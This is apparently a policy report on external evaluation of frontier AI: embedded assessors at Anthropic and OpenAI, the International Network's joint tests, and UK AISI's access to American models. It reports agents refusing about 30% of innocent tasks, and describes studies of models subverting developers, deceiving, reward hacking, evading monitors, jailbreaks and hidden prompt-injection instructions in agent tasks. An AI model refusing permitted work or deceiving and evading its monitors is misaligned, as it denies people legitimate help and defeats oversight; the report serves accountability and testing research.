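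Anthropic writes that evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate and hold no equity in it. Accenture meets this standard less well than METR. It receives a fee and, as Tom's Guide points out, has also run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four study how models behave in training or inside the company, and whether the safeguards work.

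Apollo has the most detailed terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will supply selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), along with computing power, relevant data and records of flagged behaviour.

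Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

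METR will first assess OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will cover the software that monitors agents. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

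Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Its work is therefore closer to consultancy than to an assessment on the public's behalf.

| Assessor | What it may examine | Who pays | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
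| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and staff knowledge relevant to risk | METR, mostly from donations | METR decides; Anthropic may redact narrow, predefined categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards; detailed access still unsettled in September | Anthropic | Anthropic probably must approve, as for other new evaluators |
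| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Unclear | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, mostly from donations | METR reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests, with approved models, documents and researchers | Unclear | Transluce reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material |
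| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Goodfire publishes some findings; OpenAI may redact confidential material |

### How the terms compare with the conditions

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the terms of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. METR takes no payment for the work, controls its conclusions, and can publicly dispute redactions. Its access falls slightly short because Anthropic withholds legal advice and usually architecture, while the letter would exclude only the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic's other two agreements, with SecureBio and Accenture, fall further short because SecureBio lacks editorial control and Accenture has the kind of commercial relationship the letter rules out.

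OpenAI has brought in more organisations than Anthropic, but they cover a narrower range of risks. All four work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, while Anthropic has a specialist looking at biological weapons. The letter also has no equivalent of OpenAI's attestation rule. The rule may stop an evaluator from publishing a rumour as fact, but it gives OpenAI a say over testimony that evaluators cannot confirm from records, which may include what employees say about pressure from managers.

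Neither company appears to have offered evaluators much protection against retaliation. NDTV's coverage of Anthropic's terms and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mention no guarantee of continued access after a critical report and no protection from lawsuits.

OpenAI does better by Apollo's standards. It gives both Apollo and METR material from training, which Apollo argued outsiders needed. Apollo may also explain how redactions affected its conclusions, which helps it follow its rule against misrepresentation. An assessor with the same rule could accept SecureBio's terms only if it could withhold its name from a version it considered misleading. Conflicts of interest are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols,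 and Anthropic excludes evaluators with equity. Apollo's rule covers individuals with a financial interest, so on its own it would not cover a partnership between firms like Anthropic and Accenture.

### Whether OpenAI met Altman's pledge

Critics of OpenAI's first phase mostly compare the access it gave assessors with the phrase "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve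 individual members of some teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

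The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee who could speak only to listed colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to do an ordinary job there. But the assessors still see far more than most outside testers, and a first phase may lead to a second. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning an overpromise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which is some evidence for Korbak's view. The programme probably does satisfy the Accord, which requires very little.

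### How payment and access can bias an assessor

An evaluator that hopes for repeat business from a lab has a reason to choose a gentler test, or to describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement, without writing anything false. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that firms dependent on the labs for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". The incentive is stronger when the evaluator also does other business with the lab. If Accenture earned more from its partnership with Anthropic than from evaluating it, a harsh report could cost the firm much more than the evaluation fee.

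METR is better protected, because it has large donations. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may pay over several years, but METR could clearly manage financially without any one developer's goodwill. The free model access and tokens it gets from developers would still be expensive to replace. Donations can also bias an assessor, because donors who worry about catastrophic risk may be more willing to fund an organisation that keeps finding it, though I know of no evidence that this has changed METR's results.

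Assessors with inside access can be misled even when everyone is honest, because someone has to decide which records are relevant and the assessors reason from that selection. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Had they left after two days, they might have reached different conclusions without knowing that anything was missing. There was also so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's.

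The risk of losing access is the hardest of these problems to remove, because it can influence evaluators even when the developer makes no threat. METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls.

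There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access. In May, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than it gave any other evaluator. But this is a single case under intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny, or after a finding that delayed a profitable product.

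A pooled fund could replace Anthropic's payments to Accenture, but it could not secure METR a place inside OpenAI. Only a legal right of entry would let an assessor publish without worrying about whether it would be invited back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that banks have no power to remove their examiners.

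### What a foreign government can learn

These agreements are contracts between American companies and private assessors, so they give foreign governments no special access. A foreign government can still read the public reports, which should contain judgments it could not form from company publications. It could learn from METR's work at Anthropic whether a well-informed outsider thinks the company is managing its risks and reporting its incidents fairly. It could also learn from Apollo's work at OpenAI whether the company's monitors would notice a model working against its instructions. Both findings would help a government decide how urgently to prepare for another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

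The government cannot choose the questions or see the redacted evidence. It may also struggle to compare the companies, even though METR works in both. At Anthropic, METR can look across most of the company's risk work, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. If METR reports fewer problems at OpenAI, that could be because OpenAI is safer or because METR examined less of it.

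Common reporting rules would help a little. Canada's industry department has published principles for what evaluators should disclose, meant to make results easier to compare and interpret across organisations (ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*). If every embedded team listed the systems it examined and the requests the company refused, readers could at least see where two investigations differed.

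Governments can also learn from the assessors' general experience. METR states on its website that it is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. METR can advise them on what access to demand and which tests fail, but its confidentiality agreements prevent it from sharing what it saw at Anthropic.

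## Joint tests by the International Network of government institutes

While the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under private contracts, governments have tested models together through the International Network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, each represented by its AI institute or a similar office. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they published reports on three joint exercises, which they ran mainly to learn how to test a model so that institutes in different countries get comparable results.

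### The founding and the change of name

The members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes a technical forum with four priorities: research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and help for countries at every level of development. The members wrote that they might run joint tests and share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so no member was obliged to share anything with the others.

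The United States was the first chair. It hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The Network had not settled on a chair between the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and July, according to an overview by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. The overview lists the change of US administration and the renaming of Britain's institute among the developments of that period.

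In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, which it says must keep pace with AI. It also argues that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. According to MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, the head of South Korea's institute said that rapid advances in AI required the Network to realign its priorities.

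Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, note that the British and American institutes had dropped the word before the Network did. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* interprets the change more favourably, as a move by the members from a sometimes ambiguous idea to more technical work. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published three weeks before the announcement, had already argued that Britain was moving away from AI safety to align itself with new American priorities. The US government says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

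The new name probably changed the tests less than the critics suggest, because the institutes were already focusing on testing methods in November 2024. The stated purpose changed more. The founding statement described the members as bodies that suggest ways to reduce harm from AI, whereas the 2025 announcement is about measuring what AI can do and building trust in it. This gives a government less basis for asking the Network to warn it about a dangerous model.

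### The three exercises compared

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each half, plus others in side tests |
| Main test material | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and academic questions in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
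| Who ran the models | The three leaders | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore, France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia |
| United States in the full report's list of participants | Yes | No | No |

### How one model got three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to see what happened when three teams ran the same tests, and expected to learn little about the model itself. The members acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models score too near the top for the test to distinguish between them.

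The teams got different scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how the scoring software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

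The model had not changed. A ministry that had only Singapore's first figure would have believed that the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the corrected figure was about one in 26.

After debugging, the three institutes' results still differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents answers. The UK measured an F1 score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. F1 combines precision and recall and is out of 100 here. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. No team had made a mistake, but the British score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is closer to what the model can do with carefully refined instructions.

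If ten governments had agreed to buy only models that score at least 80 on this test, Llama would have passed in Washington and failed in London. The problem gets worse if the test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, because the team that puts the least work into its prompts will tend to report the lowest, and so most reassuring, score. Before they agree on the testing software, governments that want to rely on one score therefore have to agree whether it should measure the best a model can do or its ordinary behaviour.

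The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design the next test.

### Safeguards and graders in ten languages

The Network presented a joint testing exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports on whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, though the exercise also had a cybersecurity part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages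 and wrote the grading guide. Each institute's own people then graded the responses in one to three languages.

On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with at least one of the models giving an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

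A third model graded the same answers, since paying people to read thousands of responses is slow and expensive. This automatic judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, and 5% or less in English. The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named stranger's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

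The judge was fairly reliable in English but disagreed with people on almost one in five Japanese answers, so a government that checked it only in English would have overestimated its reliability in Japanese. The human grades are also somewhat uncertain, because most languages had few graders and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Member countries differ in law as well as language. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants to Canada in mind, and found that some of the prompts no longer tested misuse. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem may be illegal in one member country and legal in another, so the correct answer can differ between countries even if the translation is better.

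### Agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents and had two halves. In Singapore's half, models could use simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and received tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, like finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send money or data to a stranger. France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

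The better model passed about 46% of its tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23%. Both rates are much lower than in the February exercise, but not every failure involved harmful behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable model could score higher without being any more careful. It would help to report separate pass rates for different kinds of task, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

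Automatic graders did worse than before. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin Chinese, so a government could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

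In the cybersecurity half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary names Model F. The full report gives detailed results for Model E, so the summary probably swapped the labels, and a ministry that read only the summary would then attribute the effect to the wrong model.

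These results suggest that some settings can vary without invalidating a comparison, which qualifies the lesson of the pilot. But two models and two benchmarks are too few to predict which settings those are.

### Who took part and who ran the tests

The United States almost certainly did not take part in the July exercise and probably did not take part in the February one. The full reports on both exercises list nine participants and leave it out, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names the same nine for February. However, Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) states that the United States was absent in July, but its count of participants implies that the country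 took part in February. The United States still contributed indirectly in July, since the institutes used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

Adan and colleagues also classified what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, and only some of the others ran any models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya's part grew from grading Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Low national income cannot fully explain their limited roles, because Canada is rich.

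This matters to a middle power that hopes to rely on joint tests. An institute that has only translated and graded can judge whether an answer in its language is harmful. But it may not be able to repeat the test when the developer updates the model, or to find the kind of scoring fault the pilot teams found by reading each other's logs.

### The July 2026 best-practice document

The Network has turned some of these lessons into advice. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. In July, at a meeting in Seoul, they released their first full guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Its main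 recommendations are:

- Score every model with the same criteria and the same grader. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do.
- Split the questions into separate sets. Evaluators use a handful to explore, typically 70–80% to refine their prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the very questions they report on.
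- Record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs.
- Check an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and report the uncertainty in the results.

The advice also includes comparing early results with published scores and investigating large gaps, so the pilot teams might have caught the GSM8K fault sooner if they had followed it. They still would not have had to agree on one SQuAD2.0 score. Two governments could follow the document and publish 73 and 83 for the same model, though readers could see why the scores differed.

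The members did not settle whether a cheaper, shortened test counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. They also have no established way to tell when a model has recognised a test but does not mention it. The document does not cover tests of safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. Safeguards and agents were the main subjects of the Network's last two exercises, so the guidance covers the easier part of what its members have tried.

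The document is not binding. It sets out what evaluators "should" do, and the Network cannot enforce it. A government could choose to require its contractors to follow it.

The United States had considerable influence on the text, even though it is missing from the later test reports. The document builds on NIST's draft guidance for automated benchmarks and refers evaluators to it throughout. NIST wrote in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts. Most of the advice is ordinary good laboratory practice, but the country where most leading developers are based has had a large part in deciding how other governments should measure those developers' models.

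### The case for agreeing on measurement first

In the joint exercises, the Network's members tested models that were already available. UK AISI has tested unreleased models, but under its own arrangements. The Network did not set out to judge developers, and its members did not examine any company's records, staff or internal systems in the exercises. They also deliberately made it hard to compare models. Vij and colleagues name their two models but do not say which got which score, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the focus was "not ranking models". None of the published reports describes a joint decision by the members to buy, restrict or warn against a model.

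Some of the work has reached developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the ten-language exercise in discussing how attackers can exploit weaker safeguards outside English. The citation shows that the industry body read the report, but not that any company changed a model because of it.

The members argue for starting with measurement because governments and businesses need reliable tests to judge whether AI suits their purposes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that agreement among leading institutes should make different evaluations easier to compare. The pilot supports this, because if ten governments had tried to agree on a response to Llama's SQuAD2.0 result, they would first have had to argue about whose result to use, and a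 developer that disliked one government's figure could have quoted another's.

But the members have been slow to agree on method. The first full guidance came 20 months after the Network's founding and mostly leaves agents for later, though METR had published its report on the agents inside four companies two months earlier. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. After Seoul, the members planned to work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

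They may not need to finish that work before testing a model for a practical purpose. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Network could follow that advice in its next exercise by choosing a model that several members are considering buying and agreeing in advance what score would worry them. The pilot teams found and fixed their GSM8K fault within two months because they had run a real test and could read each other's logs.

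## Britain's AI Security Institute and access that depends on the United States

Separately from the International Network's joint exercises, UK AISI tests models before their developers release them. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Five months later, Anthropic released an updated Mythos without giving it to the institute first. Newspapers then reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers.

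### How UK AISI gets models

The British government set up the institute in 2023. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no legal power to make a company hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it this power would take legislation.

The government also says little about which developers cooperate. In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google had given it to Gemini 3. He answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a developer has stopped cooperating.

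The institute mainly offers developers expertise. It has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, The Star reports. The British figure probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but still large. The institute had more than 100 technical staff at the start of 2026. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that it can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary because it counts their pay as research spending. The institute also hires faster than other departments.

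The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it avoids some of the pressures on private assessors, such as Accenture's need for fees from developers and METR's need for donations. It can also use information that a nonprofit would struggle to get, and it argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security knowledge into their tests. Like METR, however, it still needs developers to invite it to assess their models.

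Developers get useful results in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute evaluated 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them do illicit tasks, and that every model was vulnerable. Those results were anonymous, which made them less useful to ministries.

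The institute's work on Mythos Preview was more useful to its own government. Within six days of Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk of cyberattacks and what to do about it.

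### The joint tests with the United States in 2024

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. The AI Security Institute's list of posts shows that they published two joint evaluations that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings together.

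The evaluations named the models and described their strengths and weaknesses. Raconteur reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, but that testers found several ways around its safeguards. The o1 model did worse than an older OpenAI model on general reasoning and coding, but about as well in biology. A ministry choosing between suppliers could use findings like these, but not the anonymised scores from the International Network's later exercises.

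This arrangement had advantages that a larger group would find hard to reproduce. Both governments had voluntary agreements with the same developers, and the United States was the host state, so neither had to ask a third country for permission. The United States also had little reason to fear that Britain would learn something about an American model that CAISI did not know.

The two institutes have continued to work together since the change of US administration. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Kimi K3 has open weights, so anyone can download it. The assessment is therefore little evidence of whether the US government would let Britain see a secret American model.

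### CAISI and the powers behind it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American models on a voluntary basis too. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Cybersecurity Dive calls this a significant reversal, because the Trump administration had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI that it considered too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos. It was unclear what standards CAISI would use.

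CAISI has much less money than UK AISI, but it is part of the US government, which can restrict what American companies share abroad. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to disable them for everyone days after their release, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

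The White House has also used requests. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two unnamed people later told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the White House called participation voluntary. But a company that just had to withdraw its best models because of an export order will probably take such a request seriously.

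By August the administration was also finalising a security review of advanced models before release. It planned to cover only closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)).

### How the access dispute began

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it before release, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

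Statements from Anthropic and the institute's director confirm that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute was talking to Anthropic and other companies every day.

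Neither statement explains why Anthropic withheld the model. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to, but the Financial Times could not confirm this, according to a summary in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The institute's nationality alone does not explain the decision well. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute was allowed to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. OpenAI also let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

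On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly made both this request and the June request about GPT-5.6. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

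The three parties gave different amounts of explanation:

- **United States.** The unnamed official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
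- **The companies.** Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.
- **Britain.** The government said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). It did not criticise the request in that statement.

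The White House likely made the request, since unnamed officials on both sides confirmed it. The terms are less certain. The official said American agencies would test models first and partners would follow. This could fit with the institute's earlier tests of Mythos 5 and Astra, if American agencies had finished with those models before the British received them. But going second can do almost as much harm as a ban, because if the US review ended a day before release, the institute would have no time to find a flaw that the developer could fix.

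### The talks and the statement of 12 October

The British government had begun to worry about access before the dispute became public. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted the institute at the UN General Assembly as a leader in AI safety. He met President Trump there on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Burnham wanted a single set of global principles for AI, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

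On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day, Narayan said in a speech that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had worked for weeks with the US government and developers to "retain" early access, at the UN and at a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

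Narayan's statement is good evidence that the institute had access to at least one new American model, but weaker evidence that the dispute was over. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model he named is Google's. The Indian Express notes that he did not specify all the models and that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence is the Telegraph's report and Narayan's general assurance that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

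Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Anthropic's most capable model, the gap in access began no later than 1 September, so it lasted at least 40 days. The institute could still publish work on models it already had. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it published an evaluation of attacks that GPT-6 Astra had carried out in simulations.

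It is also unclear why the Americans changed their minds. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited the Dumfries House summit with bringing ministers and executives together. British lobbying may have persuaded the White House, or American agencies may have finished their review. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

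### Why expertise was not enough

The institute's expertise probably earned it access. Anthropic let it test Mythos Preview when no other foreign government body could, and it produced results quickly that were widely cited. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. But although expertise gives a developer a reason to cooperate, the developer's own government can still prevent it from doing so. The White House reportedly interrupted the arrangement without a new law or formal order.

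Observers disagreed about what this meant for Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, it might see early British access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

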